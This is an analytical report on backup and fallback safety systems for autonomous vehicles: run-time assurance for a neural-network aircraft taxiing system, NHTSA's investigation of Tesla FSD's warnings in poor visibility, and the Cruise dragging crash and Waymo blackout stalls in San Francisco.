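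The 20.7% figure is uncertain because about a third of the failures lack complete records. It also depends on a strict definition of success. One run counts as a silent failure even though its final answer was correct, because the verifier had accepted a message with three pieces of evidence missing. MCP-Injector's judge, by contrast, gave almost full marks to unit conversions without any evidence. The two studies would therefore classify the same unsupported answer quite differently, so their failure rates are not comparable.

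Adding a route did little to reduce silent failures. In the runs with complete records, it cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but silent failures only fell from 17.6% to 16.6% of all runs, so their share of all failures rose from about a fifth to about half.

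## A backup controller for an aircraft steered by a neural network

An aircraft rolling towards the edge of a runway needs a backup that takes over almost at once. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) describes one that the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace and three research partners built for Deep Taxi, Boeing's experimental system for taxiing with a camera and a neural network. In run-time assurance, engineers add monitors that check the system while it operates and switch to a simpler, safer behaviour when necessary, instead of trying to prove in advance that the network is always right.

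### The taxiing network

The network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centre line from camera images. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes TaxiNet, a Boeing network for the same task that uses a forward-facing camera on the right wing. TaxiNet outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line (the cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the line (the heading error). A conventional controller turns these into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

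Such networks are large. The one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), also for taxiing, has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. This is a problem for certification, because the aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Cofer (2020) points out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that engineers can't trace anything in a network's code back to a requirement. The usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code doesn't help either.

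### Simplex and the recoverable set

The taxiing system is based on the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines a capable controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple, verified backup, and a switch selects which one is in control. The Boeing 777, for example, pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with a second one based on the older 747.

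The switch has to act while the backup can still keep the system safe. The recoverable set contains all the states, such as combinations of position, speed and heading, from which the backup can do this. Suppose the backup can only brake, and the aircraft is moving towards an obstacle at 5 metres per second (m/s). The aircraft is in the recoverable set when the obstacle is 20 metres away, but not at 3 metres, when it is too late for the backup to prevent a collision.

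This means the switch doesn't have to determine whether the network's latest command is correct, which is often impossible. Sha (2008) explains that a system can safely execute a command whose correctness is unknown as long as engineers can establish that the resulting state is safe.

The recoverable set also depends on the condition of the aircraft and the runway. Worn brakes or a wet runway make it smaller, so a switch designed for good brakes may act too late. Engineers normally have to verify the backup in advance as well. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this advance verification, which allows more capable backups that are hard to verify.

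### A switching rule for an obstacle ahead

If the backup can only brake, the switch should activate it when

distance ≤ v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the aircraft covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. The aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, taxis at 5 m/s. With an assumed delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², it rolls 2.5 metres during the delay and another 6.25 metres while braking, so the limit is 8.75 metres.

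| Case | Brake at or below |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s, 0.5 s delay, 2 m/s² braking | 8.75 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 11.25 m |
| Measured distance up to 1 m too long | 9.75 m |
| Braking of only 1 m/s² | 15 m |
| Speed of 2.5 m/s | 2.8 m |
| Speed of 10 m/s | 30 m |

Wrong assumptions can cause a collision even if the switch follows the rule exactly. If the real delay is 1 second but the limit is still 8.75 metres, the brakes take effect only 3.75 metres before the obstacle, and the aircraft hits it at about 3.2 m/s. If the sensor instead overstates the distance by 1 metre, the aircraft is really 7.75 metres away when the switch acts, and it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s.

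The delay t has to include all the time from the first moment of danger until braking begins. If the monitor checks the distance five times per second, the aircraft can travel a metre between two checks. The delay also includes the time a monitor needs to recognise a bad image, and slow recognition is the concern with Tesla's detection of degraded camera vision. Engineers therefore have to use the longest plausible delay rather than the average.

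### Monitors and fallback actions

The taxiing system protects against leaving the runway sideways. According to Cofer's 2020 slides, three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the neural network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
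- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier GPS or vision estimate. It is the last resort.

The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. As an invented example, a constant error of 0.05 m/s in the sideways velocity shifts the estimated position by 3 metres in a minute. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the sideways acceleration shifts it by 18 metres in that time, because the error accumulates first in the velocity and then in the position. The vision monitor measures the position directly, so the system uses it to reset the GPS estimate.

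A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. The contingency manager then issues one of three commands (normal, slow or halt) based on the aircraft's current position and the predicted position at which it would stop. If the aircraft is heading 10 degrees away from the centre line and brakes without steering, it drifts sideways by its stopping distance times the sine of 10 degrees. With the numbers above, that is about 1.5 metres at 5 m/s and 0.5 metres at 2.5 m/s. Slowing down therefore enlarges the recoverable set. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, which can avoid an unnecessary stop on the runway.

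The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that the code meets them. The proof doesn't show that the specifications contain the right braking distance or that the sensor readings are correct. Cofer also raises the more basic question of whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, since GPS and painted lines give the aircraft's position and the aircraft can stop. Other tasks may lack such simple references.

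### The tests with badly trained networks

The team tested the system with poorly trained networks, a form of fault injection in which the fault is in the model itself. One network had learned only from morning images and had to steer at 16:00. Another had learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at 12:00. Light and shadows change with the time of day, so this is a realistic distribution shift, unlike a random change to the weights. In both cases, the monitoring system intervened, and Cofer reports that it kept the aircraft safe.

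These tests show that the architecture can work, but they provide little evidence of how reliably it works. Cofer's slides don't give the number of runs, false alarms or missed failures, or indicate whether the runs took place in a simulator or on a runway. Without such figures, nobody can calculate the residual risk using the formula from the beginning of the report. The injected faults were also the kind the design handles best, because a badly trained network doesn't affect the GPS or the brakes. The slides show no test in which the camera or a monitor failed.

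### How cautious the switch should be

A switch that acts earlier prevents more accidents but also interrupts more trips that would have gone well. Stopping on a runway is also risky if another aircraft is about to land, so one of the project's requirements was to minimize unnecessary stops.

*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* estimates how often a safety monitor would raise an alarm in a taxiing system before anyone deploys the system. The method derives conditions that the network's outputs must meet for the aircraft to stay safe, which a monitor can check during operation. It then measures how often the network makes each kind of error and calculates the probability of an alarm. If that probability is too high, the developers can improve the network instead of loosening the safety limit. The estimate holds only for images similar to those used to measure the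 errors, so a change of season or airport could make it wrong.

### Returning to normal mode

The taxiing system can recover from a temporary slow or halt command using a fourth monitor, which checks whether the current images resemble the training data. The idea is that the network is more trustworthy on familiar images, such as those it receives after the aircraft leaves a patch of unusual shadow.

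But networks also make mistakes on images much like those they trained on. A more cautious rule would also require the network's position estimate to agree with the GPS monitor for several seconds. The aircraft must also be well inside the recoverable set, or the backup could take over too late to recover from the next error.

A switch with a single limit may alternate rapidly between the two modes. Suppose the aircraft in the obstacle example brakes at 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 2 m/s². When it has slowed to about 2.8 m/s, it is 3.4 metres from the obstacle, which is just outside the limit for that speed. The switch would then release the brakes. If the network still hasn't recognised the obstacle, the aircraft speeds up until the switch applies the brakes again.

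Engineers usually prevent this with hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for returning to normal control than for leaving it. For example, the system could return only after the distance has exceeded the braking limit by at least 3 metres for two seconds. The waiting time must apply only to the return, because waiting before braking would add to the delay t. In the obstacle example, it may be best to keep the aircraft stopped until a person confirms that the way is clear.

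### When the monitor and the network share a camera

A monitor is of little use if it makes the same mistake as the network. The computer-vision monitor uses a different algorithm from the network, but it also needs camera images. If both use the same camera and it goes dark, neither can locate the centre line. That case is fairly harmless because missing images are easy to detect and the GPS monitor doesn't use a camera.

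A camera knocked slightly out of position is more dangerous. If the shift makes the centre line appear 2 metres left of its true position, the network and the vision monitor may agree on the same wrong position. The familiarity check may not catch the error, since a slightly shifted picture still looks like a runway.

The GPS reset could spread the error further. If the system resets the GPS estimate with the wrong value from the vision monitor, the GPS monitor also places the aircraft 2 metres off, and the inertial monitor may then start from that value too. Three monitors with different sensors would then agree because all their estimates came from one bad camera. Cofer doesn't report such a case, but it follows from the connections between the monitors. One safeguard would be to reject any reset larger than the normal drift of the GPS estimate. A second camera in a different place would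 also help, unless dirt or glare affected both.

A test for this weakness would shift the camera image by known amounts and record whether any monitor raises an alarm before the aircraft leaves its safe area. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) uses statistical analysis to find the safety boundaries of a similar camera-based system and examines failure scenarios.

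### Later flight tests

The Collins team next worked on collision avoidance, where the backup can't stop the aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. The assurance software predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether each route keeps enough distance between them, and selects one. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

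A separate mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The network did turn away as expected when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. This is a good argument for run-time assurance, since developers may not find every such failure before a flight.

NASA has flown small drones with onboard functions that detect hazards and command an evasive manoeuvre. Ancel (2024) describes how the team built several of these functions with run-time assurance.

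The most demanding flights used a modified F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a safety system called Guardrails completed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. Guardrails gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to avoid an abrupt switch, which can cause rapid alternation between the two. The flights are strong evidence that a backup can work on a fast aircraft. However, the system limited a human pilot rather than a neural network, and 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% even if the tests were independent.

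Boeing continued its work on taxiing in 2025, when it tested automatic taxiing with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes the system as based on machine learning and the tests as part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Boeing (2025) says pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft, as they do with an autopilot, which makes them part of the fallback. Boeing's account gives no failure rates and doesn't mention run-time assurance.

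### Standards and regulators in 2025 and 2026

ASTM F3269, a run-time assurance standard first published in 2017, describes how to limit the behaviour of drones that contain functions too complex to verify. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind its second revision. According to Cofer's 2020 slides, the long-term aim is for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept the monitors as sufficient protection, so that developers can update the complex function without recertifying the whole drone.

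This would make it much easier to improve a network after deployment. The team would still have to repeat the fault injections after each update, because the monitors may miss more of the new network's errors.

A standard for developing the networks themselves, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing it jointly to cover machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025, Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting reports to follow in mid-2027.

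EASA has moved further towards binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It opened them to comments for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal sets new requirements that don't depend on the technology used, rather than adapting existing regulations. These include requirements for transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life cycle.

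In June 2026, EASA followed with a draft of wider technical guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and systems with little or no human intervention. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough on its own. This warning applies to any fallback that relies on a pilot noticing an error in time.

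The US FAA has a roadmap with principles and priorities for AI safety. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still called for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. A backup controller therefore doesn't yet make it easy to get a vision network approved for a highly critical role. Cofer expected in 2023 that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs would be approved for such roles first, because engineers can test or analyse them far more completely than a network that reads camera images.

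## Tesla's detection of degraded camera vision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on the driver as its backup. The aircraft in the previous section slows or stops automatically when its monitors detect a problem, but a Tesla driver first has to notice that something is wrong. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether the software warns drivers in time when the cameras' view is poor.

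### A driver as the backup

FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must always watch the road and be ready to intervene. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then added software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' view gets worse. In the fallback formula, FSD is the main system, this software is the monitor and the driver is the backup.

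Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar by claiming that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise, and that people also drive with their eyes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, which quotes him, objects that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar. Even if radar is too noisy to improve driving in clear weather, it could provide an independent check on a blinded camera. Without a second type of sensor, the software has to assess image quality mainly from the images themselves.

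NHTSA's investigation covers only visibility problems that the car can't fix, such as fog, airborne dust and strong glare. It doesn't cover ordinary rain or darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle.

These conditions can also impair the driver's vision, so the driver, as the backup, may fail for the same reason as the main system. Glare can blind a camera without bothering the driver, who then has no reason to suspect a problem unless the software raises an alert. In fog, the driver can see that visibility is poor but may assume that FSD can cope. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, suggested that drivers in the early crashes may not have known they were responsible for deciding where and when to use the system.

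### Time available for a handover

The handover has four stages: the software detects the problem, it alerts the driver, the driver reacts, and the car brakes or swerves. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) when fog or glare hides a stationary car ahead. The values in this example are assumed for illustration, not measured from FSD or its drivers.

| Stage | Assumed time | Distance travelled |
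|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1 s | 30 m |
| Alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Human reaction | 2 s | 60 m |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 180 m |

If recognition takes 1 second and the driver reacts in 2, the Tesla barely stops in time when the cameras lose sight of a stationary car 180 metres away. If either step takes 2 seconds longer, the driver starts braking only 15 metres before the stationary car and hits it at about 97 km/h. An alert one second before impact is useless here, because the Tesla crashes before the driver brakes.

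The car could shorten the total distance from 180 to about 157 metres by braking gently, at 2 m/s², during the driver's two-second reaction. If the car ahead is moving steadily at 72 km/h, the same delays and braking require a gap of only about 43 metres.

Even a prompt alert may not be enough in fog. A driver who can see only 100 metres ahead would still need 135 metres to stop, allowing for two seconds of reaction and full braking. To stop in time, the driver would have had to slow to about 89 km/h before the obstacle came into view. An alert therefore has to come early enough for the driver to adjust the speed to the visibility before an obstacle appears.

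The reaction time also depends on the driver's attention. Digital Trends (2026) describes automation complacency, in which people become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well. Tesla checks attention mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to the owner's manual, this check doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. This is a weakness because drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses when the sun is also shining into the car's cameras.

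According to the release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the driver-attention check now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses. The notes also describe the check as less strict in the driving profiles for higher speeds, where the car travels farther during each second of inattention.

### The investigation from 2024 to 2026

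On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2.41 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes that happened with FSD on, after the cars entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the number of deaths was still one. The estimated number of vehicles had risen to 3,203,754, which covers all Teslas equipped with FSD, including newer model years, and not just cars known to be faulty. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

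NHTSA also changed its description of the alleged defect, from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility in 2024 to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately in 2026. This moved the focus from the main system to the monitor, which makes sense when a human is the backup, because FSD's poor vision in fog would matter less if drivers always took over in time.

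In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes fell into each group. According to its closing document for PE24031, Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

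Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it had reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Its own analysis concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This result is weak because nobody knows whether the drivers would have responded to an earlier alert in a way that prevented those three crashes, and Tesla apparently expected no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concern covers both the original and the updated software.

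The nine crashes don't show the detector's failure rate, because they don't include the times it worked. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles would also be misleading, since the result would depend on how far people drove with FSD in fog, dust or glare.

### The evidence that NHTSA requested

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. In one, NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay on or disengage. NHTSA also asks how long after detection any alert follows, how much time passes between an alert and disengagement, and whether the car brakes or steers before it hands over control.

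For each version of the system, Tesla must describe the conditions in which FSD stays on, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise at all. The last category matters most to drivers, because FSD will not alert them. It is also the hardest to complete, since Tesla can list only the blind spots it has found. A separate request covers how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Those distances would show whether the time intervals are short enough.

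NHTSA also asks for the number of correct alerts, missed degradations, false alarms and correct silences for two versions of the detector. All four counts matter. Suppose the cameras see poorly in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 95 of those minutes but also raises false alarms in 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. About two out of three alerts are then wrong, and drivers may learn to ignore them. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses. NHTSA therefore asks what trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking.

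Changes to the alerts could affect how quickly drivers react even if detection stayed the same. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to make frequent alerts less annoying, but a driver who is looking away can easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA's letter asks why Tesla made these changes and requests any tests of whether drivers still recognised the need to intervene. It also asks whether drivers can turn off or swipe away each alert, and requests any research on their reaction times.

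NHTSA also requests the records behind Tesla's claims, covering completed and planned tests, the share of training data that shows fog, glare or dust, and the expected and actual reduction in crashes after each update. For every relevant crash, it wants the software version, the speed at impact, the time since the last visibility alert and the available video. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

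### Tesla's position and the status of the case

Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible. In connection with a separate investigation, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the company has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers FSD cannot drive by itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times.

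Some of Tesla's public statements give a different impression. The July letter quotes 15 examples, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such claims has little reason to take over in fog. NHTSA asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

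Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Even if the claim is true, a better way of reading the camera sensor can't recover light that dense fog or dust keeps from reaching the lens.

Much of Tesla's technical defence is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, because competitors could use them. Outsiders can read NHTSA's summary of the analysis of the nine crashes, but they can't check how Tesla reached its figure of three.

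NHTSA's documents state that the available data raise concerns, but not that the agency has established a defect or that an earlier warning would have prevented any particular crash. An engineering analysis is required before a recall, according to a Reuters report cited in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. NHTSA can also close a case without a recall.

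Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Those eight cover topics including crash data, test records, the history of software changes and driver alerts. The answers on time intervals and unrecognisable conditions were still due in August. The memo predates both deadlines, so it doesn't show whether Tesla met them. Digital Trends' October overview lists the engineering analysis but no recall resulting from it.

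### Why missed degradation is hard to count

A detector that misses fog leaves no record of the miss. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes of poor camera vision and the software detects 700. A search of the logs for visibility alerts returns only those 700, so the detector appears to have caught every episode. The other 300 look like ordinary driving. Most of them probably end without a crash, so nobody has a reason to examine the video.

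Drivers may not report these crashes either. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints for the case. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from media reports or from the crash reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order, and of the other two from Tesla.

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying FSD crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit of late reports, asks about system outages and faulty communication modules in the cars. One report in that audit concerns a crash that is also in the visibility investigation.

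The count also depends on which crashes NHTSA considers relevant. In 2024 it asked about crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, but in 2026 it shortened the period to 15 seconds. A crash in which the driver took control 20 seconds before impact would therefore count under the 2024 definition but not the 2026 one. However, the 2026 definition explicitly includes poor visibility that investigators identify only afterwards. The 2024 definition mentioned only conditions that the car had detected or a consumer had alleged, so it could easily leave out crashes in which the detector failed and nobody complained.

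To estimate how often its software fails to detect poor visibility, Tesla could have people label a random sample of recordings without knowing whether the software had raised an alert. The sample would have to include uneventful drives as well as crashes. By the rule of three, it would also need thousands of episodes of poor visibility to show that misses are very rare.

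## How two robotaxi fleets fell back: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

Unlike a Tesla, a robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to carry out its own fallback or ask a remote operator for help. Both choices have gone wrong in San Francisco. In 2023, a Cruise car moved without waiting for help and dragged a pedestrian. During a power cut in 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets while they waited for help, in one case delaying an ambulance.

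### The minimal risk condition

A "minimal risk condition" is the stable stop that a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE's document defining the levels of driving automation. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope.

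A car can reach this condition by stopping where it is or by pulling over. Stopping in place relies little on the car's sensors, but it may leave the car in an intersection, on tram tracks or in the path of a fire engine. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move again when it may be misreading its surroundings. It could hit a cyclist beside it or, after a collision, injure someone underneath it.

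A Cruise car's fallback depended on how much of its system still worked. With a moderate malfunction, the car pulled over to the side of the road. With a more serious one, it slowed gradually and steered out of dangerous places such as intersections. If the main driving system failed completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. These levels appear in Cruise (2024), a filing with a California regulator that includes a law firm's investigation and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

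The definition sets no minimum standard for the stopping place. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has argued for one for four years. He adds that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of J3016 rather than level 4. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while a level 4 car handles the fallback itself.

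### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan crossed an intersection side by side. A pedestrian had walked across the Cruise car's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The table gives the times from Exponent's analysis, relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

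| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. The Cruise car is tracking both. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is about 6.55 metres from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead. |
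| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h. The software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a second stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres. |

The car's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them. But it only checked whether either path would cross the car's, so it did not prepare for what might happen afterward.

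Exponent concludes that the Cruise car might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. If the car had begun braking when the Nissan hit her, it would have had about two seconds more than that. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

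The first impact might have been hard to avoid, but the fallback caused the dragging. After a collision, the software chose a response based on the type of object and the point of impact. Cruise's software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person, so the type did not cause the error. The error was in the point of impact, which the software estimated from where it had tracked the object just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

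A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software chose the less drastic response of stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and moved the car forward. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had misidentified the point of impact.

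This is a common-mode failure, because the fallback relied on the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped the second time only because her body resisted its movement and made the wheels turn at different speeds. Without that stop, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

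Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the incident. The car behaved as designed, so a fault injection campaign that only broke sensors or flipped bits could have missed the problem. A better test would simulate collisions with people in many positions, including lying on the ground. It would delete or shift the person's track in the last half second before impact and check whether the car stays still afterward.

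### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers the software of 950 driverless cars. It describes the defect as a collision detection system that could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise updated the system and states that the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but the report doesn't explain how the updated system locates a person whom the lidars can't see.

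Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the time of the crash, its cars had driven just over five million miles. If the true rate were one per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance would be about 39%, compared with about 5% at one per 100 million. A single crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

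The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later ceased operations.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. A remote operator connected to the Cruise car within five seconds, so the wait would have been short, but the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of traffic quickly. His advice is sound for a single crash, but it depends on a remote operator being available.

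### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for an answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked during smaller outages.

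Waymo (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), gives the company's timeline. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to their depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking or recalling the rest of the fleet.

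Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. They recorded 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition, in which a car can't proceed without outside help for two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, including some cars that were parked out of the way. Some cars stopped more than once, so 1,593 is not the number of stalled cars, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

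Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This suggests recognising a dark signal was not the main problem. But the 96% figure does not measure how long the cars stood still, so a car that drove on after two minutes counts the same as one that blocked a street for 40. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

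### Waymo's account and the city's

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency wrote it with the fire, police and emergency departments.

| | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1,593 stops of at least two minutes | 42 reported incidents, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday |
| Timing | Problems from about 5 p.m., service suspended at about 5:55 p.m. | A car in the way of a fire crew at about 2:20 p.m., most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. |
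| Cars moved by first responders | Two known cases | At least four incidents |
| Effect on emergency services | No estimate | One ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, two fire responses obstructed |

The ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff first called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 p.m. to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when a field team would arrive. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At the March hearing, Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for the slow hotline as well. The hotline and the cars' system for getting help therefore failed at the same time.

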